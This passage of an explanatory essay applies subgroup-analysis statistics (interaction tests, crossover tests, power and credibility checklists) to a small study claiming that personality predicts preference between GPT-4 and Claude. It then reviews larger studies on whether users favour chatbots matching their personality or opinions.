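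These figures treat the averages as normally distributed, which is only approximate because ratings stop at 5. They also assume the two models are equally good, so everything in the table is due to chance.

The last column is perhaps the most useful for interpreting the original result. The gaps for Rationals and Idealists differed by 1.5 points. If $r$ is 0.3, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest of four gaps by an average of 1.1 points. The real $r$ is unknown but is probably between 0 and 1.

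### Tests on the published ratings

All the tests below treat the person as the unit of analysis and assume $r=0$. Any positive $r$ would make the gaps less certain, so this is the most favourable assumption for the paper's conclusion, short of assuming a negative correlation, which would be strange.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 1.52 points for the Idealists' preference for Claude, and from −0.34 to 1.84 points for the Rationals' preference for GPT-4. The Rationals' interval is wider because those who used Claude disagreed more with each other, judging by the faulty standard deviations. Both intervals include zero, but they also include gaps of one and a half points, which would be very large on a scale that spans four points.

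An interaction test covers all four types at once. It compares the variance of the four gaps with the variance that luck would produce, which is the squared standard error of a gap:

$$F=\frac{\text{variance of the four gaps}}{SE_{\text{gap}}^2}=\frac{0.384}{0.154}=2.5$$

If the types did not differ, $F$ would average about 1. With four types and 32 people, it would exceed 3.01 in 5 per cent of studies, the usual threshold for significance. A value of 2.5 gives a p-value of about 0.08, so luck would produce gaps at least this uneven in about 8 per cent of studies. Replacing the impossible standard deviation of 2.30 with the largest possible value, 2.06, raises $F$ only to 2.6. Setting $r$ to 0.3 lowers it to 1.3, close to the average expected if the types did not differ.

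Some statisticians accept a p-value below 0.10 for interactions because studies often have too few participants to detect them. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, mentions this practice but adds that researchers should agree on it in advance. The interaction in this experiment would meet that threshold with $r=0$ but not with $r=0.3$.

A significant interaction need not be a crossover. The Gail-Simon test, which two medical statisticians published in 1985, addresses the narrower question of whether the gaps have opposite signs. It starts by dividing each gap by its standard error and squaring the result. It then adds up the squares separately for positive and negative gaps, and uses the smaller total:

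$$Q=\min\left(\sum_{g_k>0}\frac{g_k^2}{SE_k^2},\ \sum_{g_k<0}\frac{g_k^2}{SE_k^2}\right)$$

The test uses the smaller total because a crossover needs convincing evidence on both sides. In the experiment, the positive gaps of the Rationals, Guardians and Artisans add up to 3.98, and the Idealists' negative gap contributes 3.65. $Q$ is therefore 3.65, well short of the 5.43 needed with four subgroups. The formula in *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual page for the statistics program SAS, gives a p-value of about 0.12. Using each type's own standard error instead of a pooled one gives a $Q$ of 3.2, so the conclusion is the same. *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held, 2024) provides a few lines of code that run the test on any set of gaps and standard errors.

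Even 5.43 is probably too lenient here, because the test treats the standard errors as known, and with four people per group they are rough estimates. In *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014) relay a warning that the published critical values may not suit small samples.

Other tests for crossovers can disagree. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reanalyses an example from Gail and Simon's own paper, for which their test gives a p-value of 0.088 and a newer one gives 0.040. One alternative, the range test, uses only the largest gap in each direction, which should help it detect a crossover when a single subgroup goes against the rest. In the personality experiment, the Rationals' and Idealists' gaps are both 1.91 standard errors from zero, slightly less than the roughly 2.12 that the range test requires, so the crossover isn't significant by this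 test either.

If the true gaps equaled the observed ones, an experiment of this size would produce a significant interaction only about half the time. The pattern suggests that personality shapes preferences between models, but the experiment neither confirms this nor rules it out.

### Why separate results can't replace a direct comparison

A significant result in one subgroup and a non-significant result in another aren't enough to show that the subgroups differ. Suppose one subgroup prefers model A by 0.8 points and another prefers it by 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.35. The first preference is significant (p = 0.02) and the second is not (p = 0.15). But the difference between them is only 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.5, and chance would easily produce a difference of that size.

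In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) measured how often this shortcut misleads. They simulated medical trials in which the treatment worked equally well in every subgroup. Interaction tests wrongly showed a difference between subgroups in 5 per cent of the trials, the rate expected at the usual threshold. Testing each subgroup separately wrongly suggested a difference in 7 to 66 per cent, depending mostly on whether the treatment worked overall. The most common false finding was a significant effect in only one subgroup. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this error as one likely reason so many small studies of interactions appear to have succeeded.

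Testing each group separately can also hide a difference between groups. Neither the Rationals' gap nor the Idealists' gap is significant by itself, but the two gaps have opposite signs and differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.555. That difference is 2.7 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.012. Taken alone, it would count as significant, which seems to contradict the interaction test.

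### Star signs and the number of comparisons

The p-value of 0.012 would be valid if the researchers had decided beforehand to compare Rationals with Idealists. Their paper made no prediction about this pair, which is one of six that four types can form and has the highest and lowest gaps. Tukey's range test, which corrects for picking out the two extremes, requires a difference of 3.90 times the standard error of a single gap when there are four groups. The observed difference is 3.82 times, so it falls slightly short of significance. If $r$ is 0.3, the comparison isn't significant even without this correction.

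Splitting the results by task makes chance findings more likely. Four types and four tasks make 16 gaps, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of being significant by accident, the chance that at least one will be is $1-0.95^{16}$, or 56 per cent. The largest gap was the Guardians' preference for GPT-4 in data analysis, at 1.75 points. With only one rating per person, the standard error of such a gap is about 0.78. If the models were equally good for everyone and the 16 gaps were independent, about a third of studies would find at least one gap that large.

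Medicine's best-known warning about drawing conclusions from subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly worked. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, by EBCTCG, an Oxford-based collaboration on breast cancer trials, lists 804 deaths among the patients who received aspirin and 1,016 among those who received a placebo, in groups of almost equal size. When the investigators divided the patients by star sign, they found 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with the placebo among those born under Libra or Gemini. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9 per cent for these two signs, while it lowered them by 28 per cent for the other ten.

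An interaction test would not have shown that the star-sign result was spurious, because the results for Libra and Gemini differ from those for the other signs by about three standard errors (a p-value of roughly 0.002). The result is worthless because someone chose Libra and Gemini after seeing the data. If star signs have no effect, comparing the two worst of twelve with the rest will produce a difference of about two standard errors on average. The result is also easier to dismiss because nobody believes in a mechanism for it. It is much easier to think of a reason why Idealists would like Claude, but if chance had produced the opposite result, a reason for that would sound equally plausible.

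An earlier heart attack trial, ISIS-1, shows how unstable such findings are. In the first two days, the drug atenolol reduced deaths by 71 per cent among Leos, compared with an average of 24 per cent for the other star signs. When the investigators counted deaths over the first week instead, Scorpio was the sign with a significant benefit.

### How many people an interaction needs

The standard error of an interaction is larger than that of an overall difference, because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. For two subgroups and two models, with $n$ people in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between people, the standard error of the difference between the gaps is:

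$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance (80 per cent power), the true difference $D$ must be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives:

$$n=\frac{4\times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{D^2}\approx\frac{31.4\,\sigma^2}{D^2}$$

With a $\sigma$ of 0.77, which is what the experiment's ratings imply if $r$ is 0.3, the requirements are:

| True difference between the two gaps | People per cell | Total for two subgroups and two models |
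|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 | 33 |
| 1.0 | 19 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 298 |
| 0.25 | 298 | 1,190 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. A difference of 0.5 matters because it could mean that one subgroup prefers A by a quarter of a point and the other prefers B by the same amount. Detecting it takes 74 people per cell, but the personality experiment had four per cell.

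Giving everyone more tasks helps only a little. Extra tasks average out the variation from task to task but not the differences between lenient and strict people. With $r$ at 0.3, even an unlimited number of tasks would only reduce the number of people needed per cell from 74 to 46.

Having everyone rate both models helps much more. If $\rho$ is the correlation between people's average ratings of the two models, each subgroup needs $31.4\,(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2/D^2$ people, and each person provides ratings for both models. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, 37 people per subgroup would be enough to detect a difference of 0.5. The total would be 74 people instead of 298, although each would have to do twice as much work.

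A popular rule of thumb is that estimating an interaction takes 16 times as many people as estimating an overall effect. It comes from statistician Andrew Gelman's 2018 blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. One factor of four comes from the standard error, which is twice as large for the interaction. The other comes from assuming that the interaction is half as large as the overall effect, as when a treatment's effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other. In Gelman's 2023 explanation of the rule, the 16 falls to 4 if the effects are 10 and 30, and to 1 if they are 0 and 40.

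The rule works poorly when opposite preferences cancel. If one subgroup's gap is +0.5 and an equally large subgroup's is −0.5, the overall gap is zero and no sample is large enough to detect it, but the interaction is a full point. The formula with $D$ avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to the overall gap. But interactions are often small. Brookes and colleagues found that when the interaction was less than a fifth of the overall effect, a trial needed at least 100 times as many people to detect the interaction as to detect the overall effect.

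Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. In Gelman's example, a study has 80 per cent power for the overall effect but only 10 per cent for an interaction half that size. The interactions that reach significance in such studies are, on average, more than three times too large, because only estimates inflated by chance reach the threshold. With four people per model, a type's gap has to be about 0.96 points to be significant on its own, even with $r=0$. A true gap of 0.3 could therefore reach significance only if it were overestimated about threefold. The gaps of 0.75 didn't reach that threshold, but the paper emphasises them because they were the largest of four, and picking the largest also tends to select overestimates.

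### How low power hides real differences

The same lack of power makes studies miss many real crossovers. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, simulated trials of 200 people with six patterns of crossover, in which the treatment helped some subgroups and harmed others. Depending on the pattern, the ordinary interaction test was significant in 77 to 100 per cent of the trials, but the Gail-Simon test detected the crossover in only 4 to 76 per cent. The Gail-Simon test did worst when a few subgroups had small effects in the opposite direction to the rest.

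Boos and colleagues worry about researchers who find a significant interaction, run a Gail-Simon test to see whether it matters, get a non-significant result and conclude that the overall average applies to everyone. For AI models, that would mean telling a minority of users that the most popular model is best for them because a weak test failed to prove otherwise.

Bayman and colleagues reanalysed a trial of cooling during brain surgery, in which even 1,001 patients were too few to settle whether cooling had opposite effects on men and women. Among men, 69 per cent of the cooled patients recovered well, against 57 per cent of the others. Among women, it was 64 against 66 per cent. The interaction test was significant (p = 0.03), while the Gail-Simon test was not (p > 0.2). As an alternative, they used a Bayesian analysis, which gives the probability of a crossover instead of a yes-or-no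 answer. That probability rose from 16 per cent before the data to 64 per cent after. But the probability that cooling made a difference of at least ten percentage points in opposite directions for men and women was practically zero, so the crossover, if there was one, was too small to matter for at least one sex. It would be useful to distinguish between any reversal and one large enough to matter in ratings too, because a gap of −0.05 is technically a reversal but no reason to choose a different model.

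Some crossovers are real and important. Tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot, reduced deaths from bleeding by about a third in patients treated within an hour of injury, but seemed to increase them by 44 per cent in those treated after more than three hours. The p-value for the interaction was below 0.0001. A doctor who looked only at the average effect would give the drug to patients it may harm.

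### Medicine's criteria for a credible subgroup claim

Most subgroup claims are never tested in a second study, so medical researchers have developed checklists for judging them. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) reduced 36 criteria from the literature to a checklist of five questions for individual trials, called ICEMAN. After choosing one of four answers to each question, the user rates the claim's overall credibility from very low (less than a 25 per cent chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75 per cent).

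The checklist is for randomised trials of treatments, and it isn't clear that Yunusov and colleagues assigned people to models at random. Its questions still carry over well:

| ICEMAN question | The personality experiment | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | The paper contains no prediction about which type would prefer which model | Probably lower |
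| Does earlier evidence support it? | The paper cites research on personality and trust in robots, but none on these preferences | Probably lower |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | The p-value is about 0.08 under the most favourable assumption | Definitely lower |
| Did they test only a few characteristics, or correct for the number? | They report results only for personality, but also recorded gender, education and use of AI | Unclear |
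| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points? | The questionnaire fixed the four types in advance, although personality is continuous | Probably higher |

According to the checklist's manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, a single answer of "definitely lower" usually limits a claim to moderate credibility, and a claim with only unfavourable or unclear answers has very low credibility. Four of the five answers for the experiment's claim are unfavourable or unclear, so its credibility is low to very low. For such claims, the manual recommends applying the overall result to every subgroup, which here means treating the two models as about equally helpful for all four types until there is better evidence.

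The third question counts no more than the others. Schandelmaier and colleagues point out that a claim resting only on a very low p-value can still have low credibility, which is how the checklist screens out the star-sign finding. The manual rates the finding about tranexamic acid as only moderately credible despite its very low p-value, partly because little earlier evidence supported it. The developers admit that the cut-offs for p-values (0.05, 0.01 and 0.005) are arbitrary, and nobody has yet shown that claims with higher ratings replicate more often.

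Users of the checklist must confirm that researchers recorded the characteristic before treatment began, and only then answer its five questions. The personality experiment meets this condition because participants filled in the questionnaire first. Dividing the same participants by prompt length would not meet it, because the model's replies may have influenced how much they wrote. People who write long prompts to GPT-4 may then be different kinds of people from those who write long prompts to Claude, so a difference between the two groups would be weak evidence about the models.

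Researchers could improve the answers to the first three questions by running a replication and predicting beforehand that Rationals will prefer GPT-4 and Idealists will prefer Claude. If the true difference between the two types' gaps is 1.5 points, about 33 people of those types would be enough. If the original experiment overstated the difference by a factor of two, the same design would need about 132.

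## Larger experiments on users' personality and opinions

Several studies published in 2025 and 2026 examine how users' characteristics affect their judgement of AI, most of them with far more than 32 participants. Unlike the experiment with Keirsey types, none of them compares models from different companies. Most prompt one model to behave like different kinds of people and check whether users respond better to a chatbot that resembles them. Most also use the Big Five instead of personality types.

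### What types lose compared with traits

Sorting people into personality types discards how far each person is from the boundary between types. Someone barely more outgoing than average counts as an extrovert, as does the most outgoing person in the sample, while someone who answered just one question differently can count as an introvert.

Suppose a trait is normally distributed and researchers split people at the average. Each half is then, on average, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ or about 0.8 standard deviations from that point. In the earlier example, where the rating gap rises by 0.4 points per standard deviation, the two halves would have average gaps of +0.32 and −0.32 points. The split shows that the two halves prefer different models, but it hides that people near the average have almost no preference, while those two standard deviations away prefer one model by 0.8 points. It also weakens any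 correlation with the trait by a fifth, so a study needs about 57 per cent more people to detect it.

Types are unstable as well. If people take a questionnaire twice, their two scores correlate at $r$, and researchers split both sets of scores at the average, the share of people who change sides is:

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

If the correlation $r$ between people's first and second scores is 0.8, 20 per cent of them would land on the other side of a split the second time. A Keirsey type depends on two splits. The first separates people who focus on concrete facts from people who focus on abstract ideas, and the second divides each of those groups in two. If the splits are independent and equally reliable, 37 per cent of people, or about 12 in a group of 32, would get a different type the second time without having changed. With an $r$ of 0.9, it would still be 27 per cent. These figures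 are calculated, and the real rate depends on the questionnaire and on how many people score close to a boundary.

Continuous scores contain the same measurement error, but a small error only shifts a score slightly. The error still matters, especially with the short questionnaires that are common in AI research. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) measured the Big Five with four questions per trait, which gives reliabilities of 0.65 to 0.77. At a reliability of 0.7, a correlation shrinks to about 84 per cent of its true size, so experiments like theirs probably underestimate the influence of personality somewhat.

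With a continuous trait, an interaction means that the rating gap $g(t)=a+bt$ has a nonzero slope. A crossover also requires the line to pass through zero, at $t=-a/b$, within the range of real users, and the gap should be clearly positive on one side and clearly negative on the other. The papers below mostly report only the slope, but some include enough numbers to check for a crossover.

### Chatbots that mirror their users

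*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), the *Communications Psychology* study that Jones describes, reports three experiments. Participants chatted with two versions of a GPT model in random order, knowing that both were AI. They then rated six statements about each version from −2 to +2, including "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that we are similar". The average of the six ratings is an affiliation score, which measures how close people felt to the chatbot. Castiello and colleagues ran the chats on a platform made by OneReach.AI, a company with which one of them, Daniel Lametti, is affiliated.

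In the first experiment, with 89 people in the analysis, one chatbot wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. More anxious participants gave the anxious chatbot higher scores than less anxious participants did. The abstract reports this as people with anxiety having "a stronger connection" to the anxious chatbot, which is easy to misread as a preference for it over the calm one. The calm chatbot was well ahead overall, with an average of 0.61 against −0.20. The published test results imply that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 1.30 and correlated with anxiety at about 0.27. (The paper prints 0.22, which doesn't fit its own p-value and effect size.) The gap in favour of the anxious chatbot is then roughly:

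$$g(t)=-0.81+0.35\,t$$

This line reaches zero only at 2.3 standard deviations above the average level of anxiety. The estimate is rough because the anxiety scores were far from normally distributed, but it suggests that even most anxious people felt closer to the calm chatbot, so the interaction is a difference in how much closer they felt.

Opposite preferences are more plausible in the second experiment. Its 97 participants rated an extroverted chatbot at 0.55 and an introverted one at 0.36, a difference that chance could explain. More extroverted people favoured the extroverted chatbot more strongly (a correlation of 0.21, p = 0.035). The same calculation gives a gap of $0.19+0.27\,t$, which changes sign at 0.7 standard deviations below average, so about a quarter of people would favour the introverted chatbot. But someone one standard deviation below average would favour it by only 0.08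 points, with a standard error of about 0.18. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that introverts preferred the introverted chatbot. Castiello and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could test this properly.

In the preregistered third experiment, the researchers built two chatbots for each of 100 participants. One mirrored the person's Big Five profile and the other inverted it, so someone who scored high on agreeableness and low on openness also talked to a disagreeable, open-minded chatbot. Sixty-four per cent of participants gave the mirroring chatbot the higher affiliation score. The average difference was 0.57 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.78, which makes this the firmest result in the paper.

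It can't show a crossover between two models, because every participant had a different pair. It also doesn't establish that people like similarity. Most people describe themselves as agreeable (the average in Rahman and Desai's sample was 4.0 out of 5), so for most people the mirror was the nicer chatbot. A simple model separates the two explanations. Let $m$ be the user's level of a trait and $x$ the chatbot's, both measured from the midpoint of the scale, and let the user's liking for the chatbot be $\alpha x-\beta(x-m)^2$. The first term means that everyone likes chatbots with more of the trait, and the second that users dislike chatbots unlike themselves. The mirror has $x=m$ and the inverse has $x=-m$, so the mirror's advantage is:

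$$2\alpha m+4\beta m^2$$

Even if similarity has no effect ($\beta = 0$), agreeable users will prefer their mirror and disagreeable users will prefer their inverse. In the experiment, the mirror's advantage grew with the user's agreeableness, as the first term predicts. It also grew with the distance between the two chatbots (p = 0.045), as the second term predicts, but $m$ and $m^2$ rise together in a mostly agreeable sample. The mirrors also sent many more positive messages than the inverses. Similarity may well play a part, but a general liking for friendly chatbots could produce much of this result.

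### Opposite preferences among people with opposite opinions

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested extroversion again with ten times as many people and found an interaction in the opposite direction. In their experiment, 1,000 people in Britain talked with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a question such as whether the rich should pay more taxes or whether space exploration is worth the money. The prompt made the model extroverted or introverted and had it argue for or against the motion. Each person used one version, and the researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would rate a version higher if it matched them.

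For personality, the prediction failed. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted version about equally, but introverts rated the introverted version lower than extroverts did. If $p$ is the user's extroversion on a scale from −2 to +2, the regression table gives the following gap in satisfaction, in points on a five-point scale, between the introverted and the extroverted version:

$$g(p)=-0.23+0.18\,p$$

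The introverted version matches the extroverted one only at $p=1.25$. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the users' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.75, so roughly 6 per cent of participants were that extroverted. For trust, the gap is $-0.07+0.23\,p$, which changes sign at 0.29, much closer to the middle. An introvert one standard deviation below average would trust the extroverted version more by 0.22 points, which is more than two standard errors. An extrovert one standard deviation above average would trust the introverted version more by 0.12 points, which is only slightly more than one standard error. So there is decent evidence that introverts trust the extroverted version more, but weaker evidence that extroverts trust the introverted version more.

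The effects are also small. The gap in satisfaction differs by 0.27 points between users one standard deviation above average and those one standard deviation below, compared with 1.5 points between the Rationals and Idealists in the 32-person experiment. That experiment used other models and a different questionnaire, but the comparison supports the suspicion that chance inflated its figure.

Opinions had a much clearer effect. Average satisfaction was 3.43 for the version that argued for the motion and 3.54 for the version that argued against it. With each additional point of agreement with the motion, on another scale from −2 to +2, users were 0.22 points more satisfied with the first version and 0.14 points less satisfied with the second. (The paper labels these numbers $r$, the usual symbol for a correlation, but its appendix shows that they are regression slopes.) The regression coefficients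 give the gaps for users on either side:

| What users rated | User against the motion (−1) | Neutral user (0) | User in favour (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | −0.47 | −0.04 | +0.39 |
| Trust | −0.59 | −0.06 | +0.47 |
| Satisfaction | −0.49 | −0.13 | +0.23 |
| Persuasiveness | −0.57 | −0.05 | +0.47 |

Positive numbers favour the version that argued for the motion. Every gap in the outer columns is more than two standard errors from zero, and all except the +0.23 are more than four. There is good evidence for both sides of this crossover, and averages as close as 3.43 and 3.54 hide it almost completely.

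Participants were slightly more satisfied with the critical version than with the version that argued for the motion. Eder and colleagues write that participants were equally satisfied with both, but their table marks the difference as significant. Because of this difference, the satisfaction line changes sign at +0.36 instead of zero, which implies that only a little over a third of the participants would prefer the version that argued for the motion. Eder and colleagues also call the extroverted version's lead over the introverted version (3.60 against 3.37) non-significant, although in the table it is about 3.5 standard errors.

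Opposite preferences were likely here because the researchers instructed the two versions to take opposite sides. Models on the market rarely differ this much on a single question. Grouping users by opinion is also hard, because the same person may support higher taxes and oppose animal research, and would then prefer a different version for each topic. The user's opinion, the version's position and the interaction between them together explain only 3 per cent of the variation in satisfaction.

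### Experiments with practical tasks

Discussing taxes differs a lot from getting help with work. In Rahman and Desai's experiment, 150 Americans each had ten minutes to plan a day trip to New York with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The versions had low, medium or high levels of all five personality traits (with emotional stability in place of neuroticism). The medium version did best. For example, its average trust rating was 5.79 out of 7, compared with 5.30 for the low version and 5.52 for the high one.

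Rahman and Desai also calculated how closely each user's profile matched that of the chatbot. Users with a closer match gave higher ratings, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. However, the match depended heavily on which version people had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median match was 0.72 for the medium version, 0.54 for the high version and 0.30 for the low version, because few people are low on all five traits. The version that most people resembled was also the one most people liked, perhaps because extreme personalities are tiresome in a travel assistant. After the researchers accounted for the version, a closer match added a little to trust (the paper gives p-values of both 0.049 and 0.084) and made no significant difference to four other ratings. They did not test for a crossover, in which the best version depends on the user's traits.

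Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, gave the AI a description of the user instead of a personality. They randomly assigned 116 people to a generic assistant, 114 to a partly personalised one and 101 to a fully personalised one. Participants wrote a marketing campaign for a fictional lab-grown meat company. The description given to the fully personalised assistant covered the user's demographics, psychological traits, creativity and marketing experience, and included a summary of an interview about their working style.

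People with the fully personalised assistant wrote better campaigns (p = 0.005), according to an AI judge whose scores correlated at 0.72 with those of human experts. They also rated the assistance more highly. This could be because the best answer differs between users, or because the assistant's description of the user contained details, such as marketing experience, that would help with anyone's campaign. Giving some people an assistant with somebody else's description would distinguish between these explanations. In the main results, the only interaction with a user characteristic concerns marketing skills, and it isn't significant (p = 0.11). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether personality changes which assistant is better. Users' impressions of personalisation are also weak evidence, since 72 per cent of those with the generic assistant thought that it was tailored to their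 preferences.

The most thorough test of personality on a practical task is Ju and Aral's *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025). They had 1,258 people create advertisements for a think tank with an AI that could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The AI had a randomly chosen high or low level of each Big Five trait. With five traits on each side, there were 25 possible interactions between a user's trait and an AI's trait. Another 1,168 people judged the advertisements.

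Some combinations of user and AI personality affected the quality of the advertisements. The more extroverted the user, the worse a conscientious AI did compared with an unconscientious one, an effect equivalent to 0.39 standard deviations of quality. Conscientious users with an agreeable AI (0.29) and neurotic users with a conscientious AI (0.26) showed smaller effects of the same kind. All three effects remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. When Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X, those whose text was rated one standard deviation better got 7 per cent more clicks per view.

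The users' own ratings showed much less evidence that personality matters. Participants answered 35 survey questions about how well they and the AI had worked together, the experiment's closest equivalent to a helpfulness rating. None of the interactions between AI traits and users' personalities remained statistically significant after the correction, and the largest were about 0.20 standard deviations. Ju and Aral think the experiment was too small to detect effects of that size, which is plausible, since they measured personality with only ten questions. Still, even an experiment with 1,258 people provides no firm evidence that personality changes how users rate an AI they have worked with. Ju and Aral tested whether an AI trait's effect on quality varies with the user's personality, but not whether it changes from helpful to harmful.

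In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had 321 Japanese high school students answer biology questions and rate feedback from GPT-5 in six designs, such as one that highlighted keywords, one with concrete steps and one with extra praise. They used an algorithm to sort the students into three groups by their Big Five scores. The keyword design did fairly well in all three groups, and the praise design did fairly badly. The groups differed somewhat, but the significance tests compared their ratings in general, not the gaps between designs within each group, so they did not test for an interaction or a crossover. Furuhashi and colleagues warn against concluding that students with particular personality profiles prefer particular designs. The number of groups is also uncertain, a common problem with personality types,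 because the data supported either three or four.

The smallest study reports the most dramatic reversals. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) let people adjust nine features of an answer's style, such as its friendliness, complexity and use of metaphors, until they liked the answer best. More neurotic participants preferred more metaphors, and more extroverted ones preferred fewer. For some features, the estimated effect was positive at one end of a trait and negative at the other. This would be a crossover in preferences, but the study tested only whether the effect changed along the trait and did not test whether it was positive at one end and negative at the other.

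The analysis uses 162 choices from only ten participants. Each person has just one extroversion score, so the data contain at most ten levels of extroversion. If the two most neurotic people happened to enjoy metaphors, their many choices would make this look like a well-supported effect of neuroticism. Chevi and colleagues also tested nine features against six characteristics (the Big Five and trust in AI), and describe no correction for testing 54 combinations. They call the study preliminary and advise readers to interpret it with caution. Its main value is probably its method, which varies specific features of an answer and so could reveal why people disagree about two models.

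### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict most sharply over extroversion. In the second experiment by Castiello and colleagues, extroverts favoured the extroverted chatbot more than introverts did, but Eder and colleagues found that extroverts favoured it less than introverts did. One of the findings may be a fluke. The p-value was 0.035 in Castiello and colleagues' experiment and works out at about the same for satisfaction in Eder and colleagues' study, and results with p-values that high often fail to replicate.

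The two teams also asked different questions. Two of the six statements in the affiliation score are about whether the chatbot seemed similar to or different from the participant. An extrovert who notices that a chatbot is extroverted will score it higher on these statements, even if they don't enjoy the chat more or find it more useful. In the second experiment, the interaction came mainly from those two statements. In the third, participants were also more willing to chat again with the chatbot whose personality matched theirs, so noticing the resemblance doesn't fully explain that experiment's results. Eder and colleagues asked about competence, trust and satisfaction, which are closer to helpfulness.

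The activity may matter too. A quiet partner can be pleasant in a friendly chat, but in a timed debate it leaves the user to keep the conversation going. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found this harder, which would explain why they gave the introverted version lower ratings. If so, we would expect introverts to have written less to the introverted version, but the number of turns did not depend significantly on whether the personalities matched.

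Short texts also convey some traits poorly. Worry is easy to put into words, but calmness and introversion mostly show in what a person doesn't write. Castiello and colleagues suggest this as one reason calm and introverted users did not favour the chatbots that resembled them. In the debate experiment, GPT-5's answers to a personality questionnaire matched the intended personalities, scoring 5.0 out of 5 for extroversion in one version and 1.3 in the other. An AI judge also told the versions apart in 47 of 50 simulated conversations. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain whether people noticed the difference within five minutes.

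Those scores also show that the comparison is artificial, since few people would choose between an extremely outgoing and an extremely withdrawn assistant. Real models probably differ less in personality and more in accuracy, length, speed and willingness to answer. If matching has weak effects even at these extremes, it is unlikely to produce large rating gaps between two commercial models. But people might still disagree about the other differences, which these experiments kept as constant as possible by using one underlying model.

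Finally, users' ratings do not always match the measured results. Students in the biology study rated the feedback with concrete steps fairly highly, but they were less likely to correct their answers after reading it than after reading the standard feedback. In the debate experiment, people considered the version that agreed with them more persuasive, but changed their minds more after talking to the version that disagreed. Some of that change is probably regression to the mean, since people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time. The interactions that Ju and Aral found likewise appeared in the quality of the work but not reliably in users' ratings. An experiment can therefore correctly find that personality matters for one outcome and not for another.

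### How personality could affect helpfulness ratings

The oldest explanation is that people tend to like others who resemble them, and experiments since the 1990s have looked for the same effect with computers. Rahman and Desai's review of this research lists studies in which users preferred a matching personality, one in which they preferred a complementary personality, and one in which matching made no difference. The new experiments leave the evidence on personality about as mixed as before. The evidence that users prefer models that share their opinions is strong, though agreeing with somebody is a rather different kind of similarity from being equally talkative.

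Complementarity, the idea that opposites suit each other, fits only half of the debate experiment's results. Introverts preferred the extroverted version, as complementarity would predict, but extroverts should also have rated that version lower than introverts did, and the slopes for competence, trust and satisfaction are all close to zero. A simpler reading is that nearly everyone gets on with an outgoing chatbot, and introverts have particular trouble with a withdrawn one.

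Ju and Aral found that neither matching nor mismatching personalities consistently went with better text. Text was better when both partners were extroverted or both were conscientious, but also in some mismatched pairs, such as open-minded users with a conscientious AI. In the chats behind the three largest effects, the AI questioned its partner less and followed instructions more. The problem may have been that the AI was too compliant for certain users, but the differences were small and Ju and Aral analysed the chats only after they had the results.

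Yunusov and colleagues proposed a third explanation for the ratings in their experiment, which is that people have different criteria for helpfulness. This could produce opposite preferences without any resemblance between user and AI. Suppose model A is one point better than model B for precision and one point worse for understanding what the user wants. If $w$ is the weight that a user gives to precision and $1-w$ the weight for understanding, the user's gap is:

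$$g=w\cdot 1+(1-w)\cdot(-1)=2w-1$$

A user who weights precision at 0.6 prefers A by 0.2 points, and one who weights it at 0.4 prefers B by the same amount. Fairly modest differences in priorities are enough to reverse which model a user prefers, provided that each model is better than the other at something.

This explanation is probably the most relevant to choosing between real models, and the least tested. The method that Chevi and colleagues used comes closest to testing it, because it estimates how much each feature of an answer matters to different people. A proper test would vary precision and understanding separately, have a few hundred people rate every combination for helpfulness, and check whether the weight people give to each changes with their Big Five scores.

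## Rating panels recruited by age, ethnicity and politics

The HUMAINE evaluation project recruits people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Unlike most of the experiments on personality, it compares models from different companies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who judged 28 models from the same generation as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

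Petrova and both co-authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid participants. One of their main conclusions is that leaderboards built on volunteers miss differences that a properly recruited panel reveals, and Prolific would benefit if evaluators believed this. The conclusion may still be right, and they have released the votes so that others can check it.

### What the HUMAINE panel found

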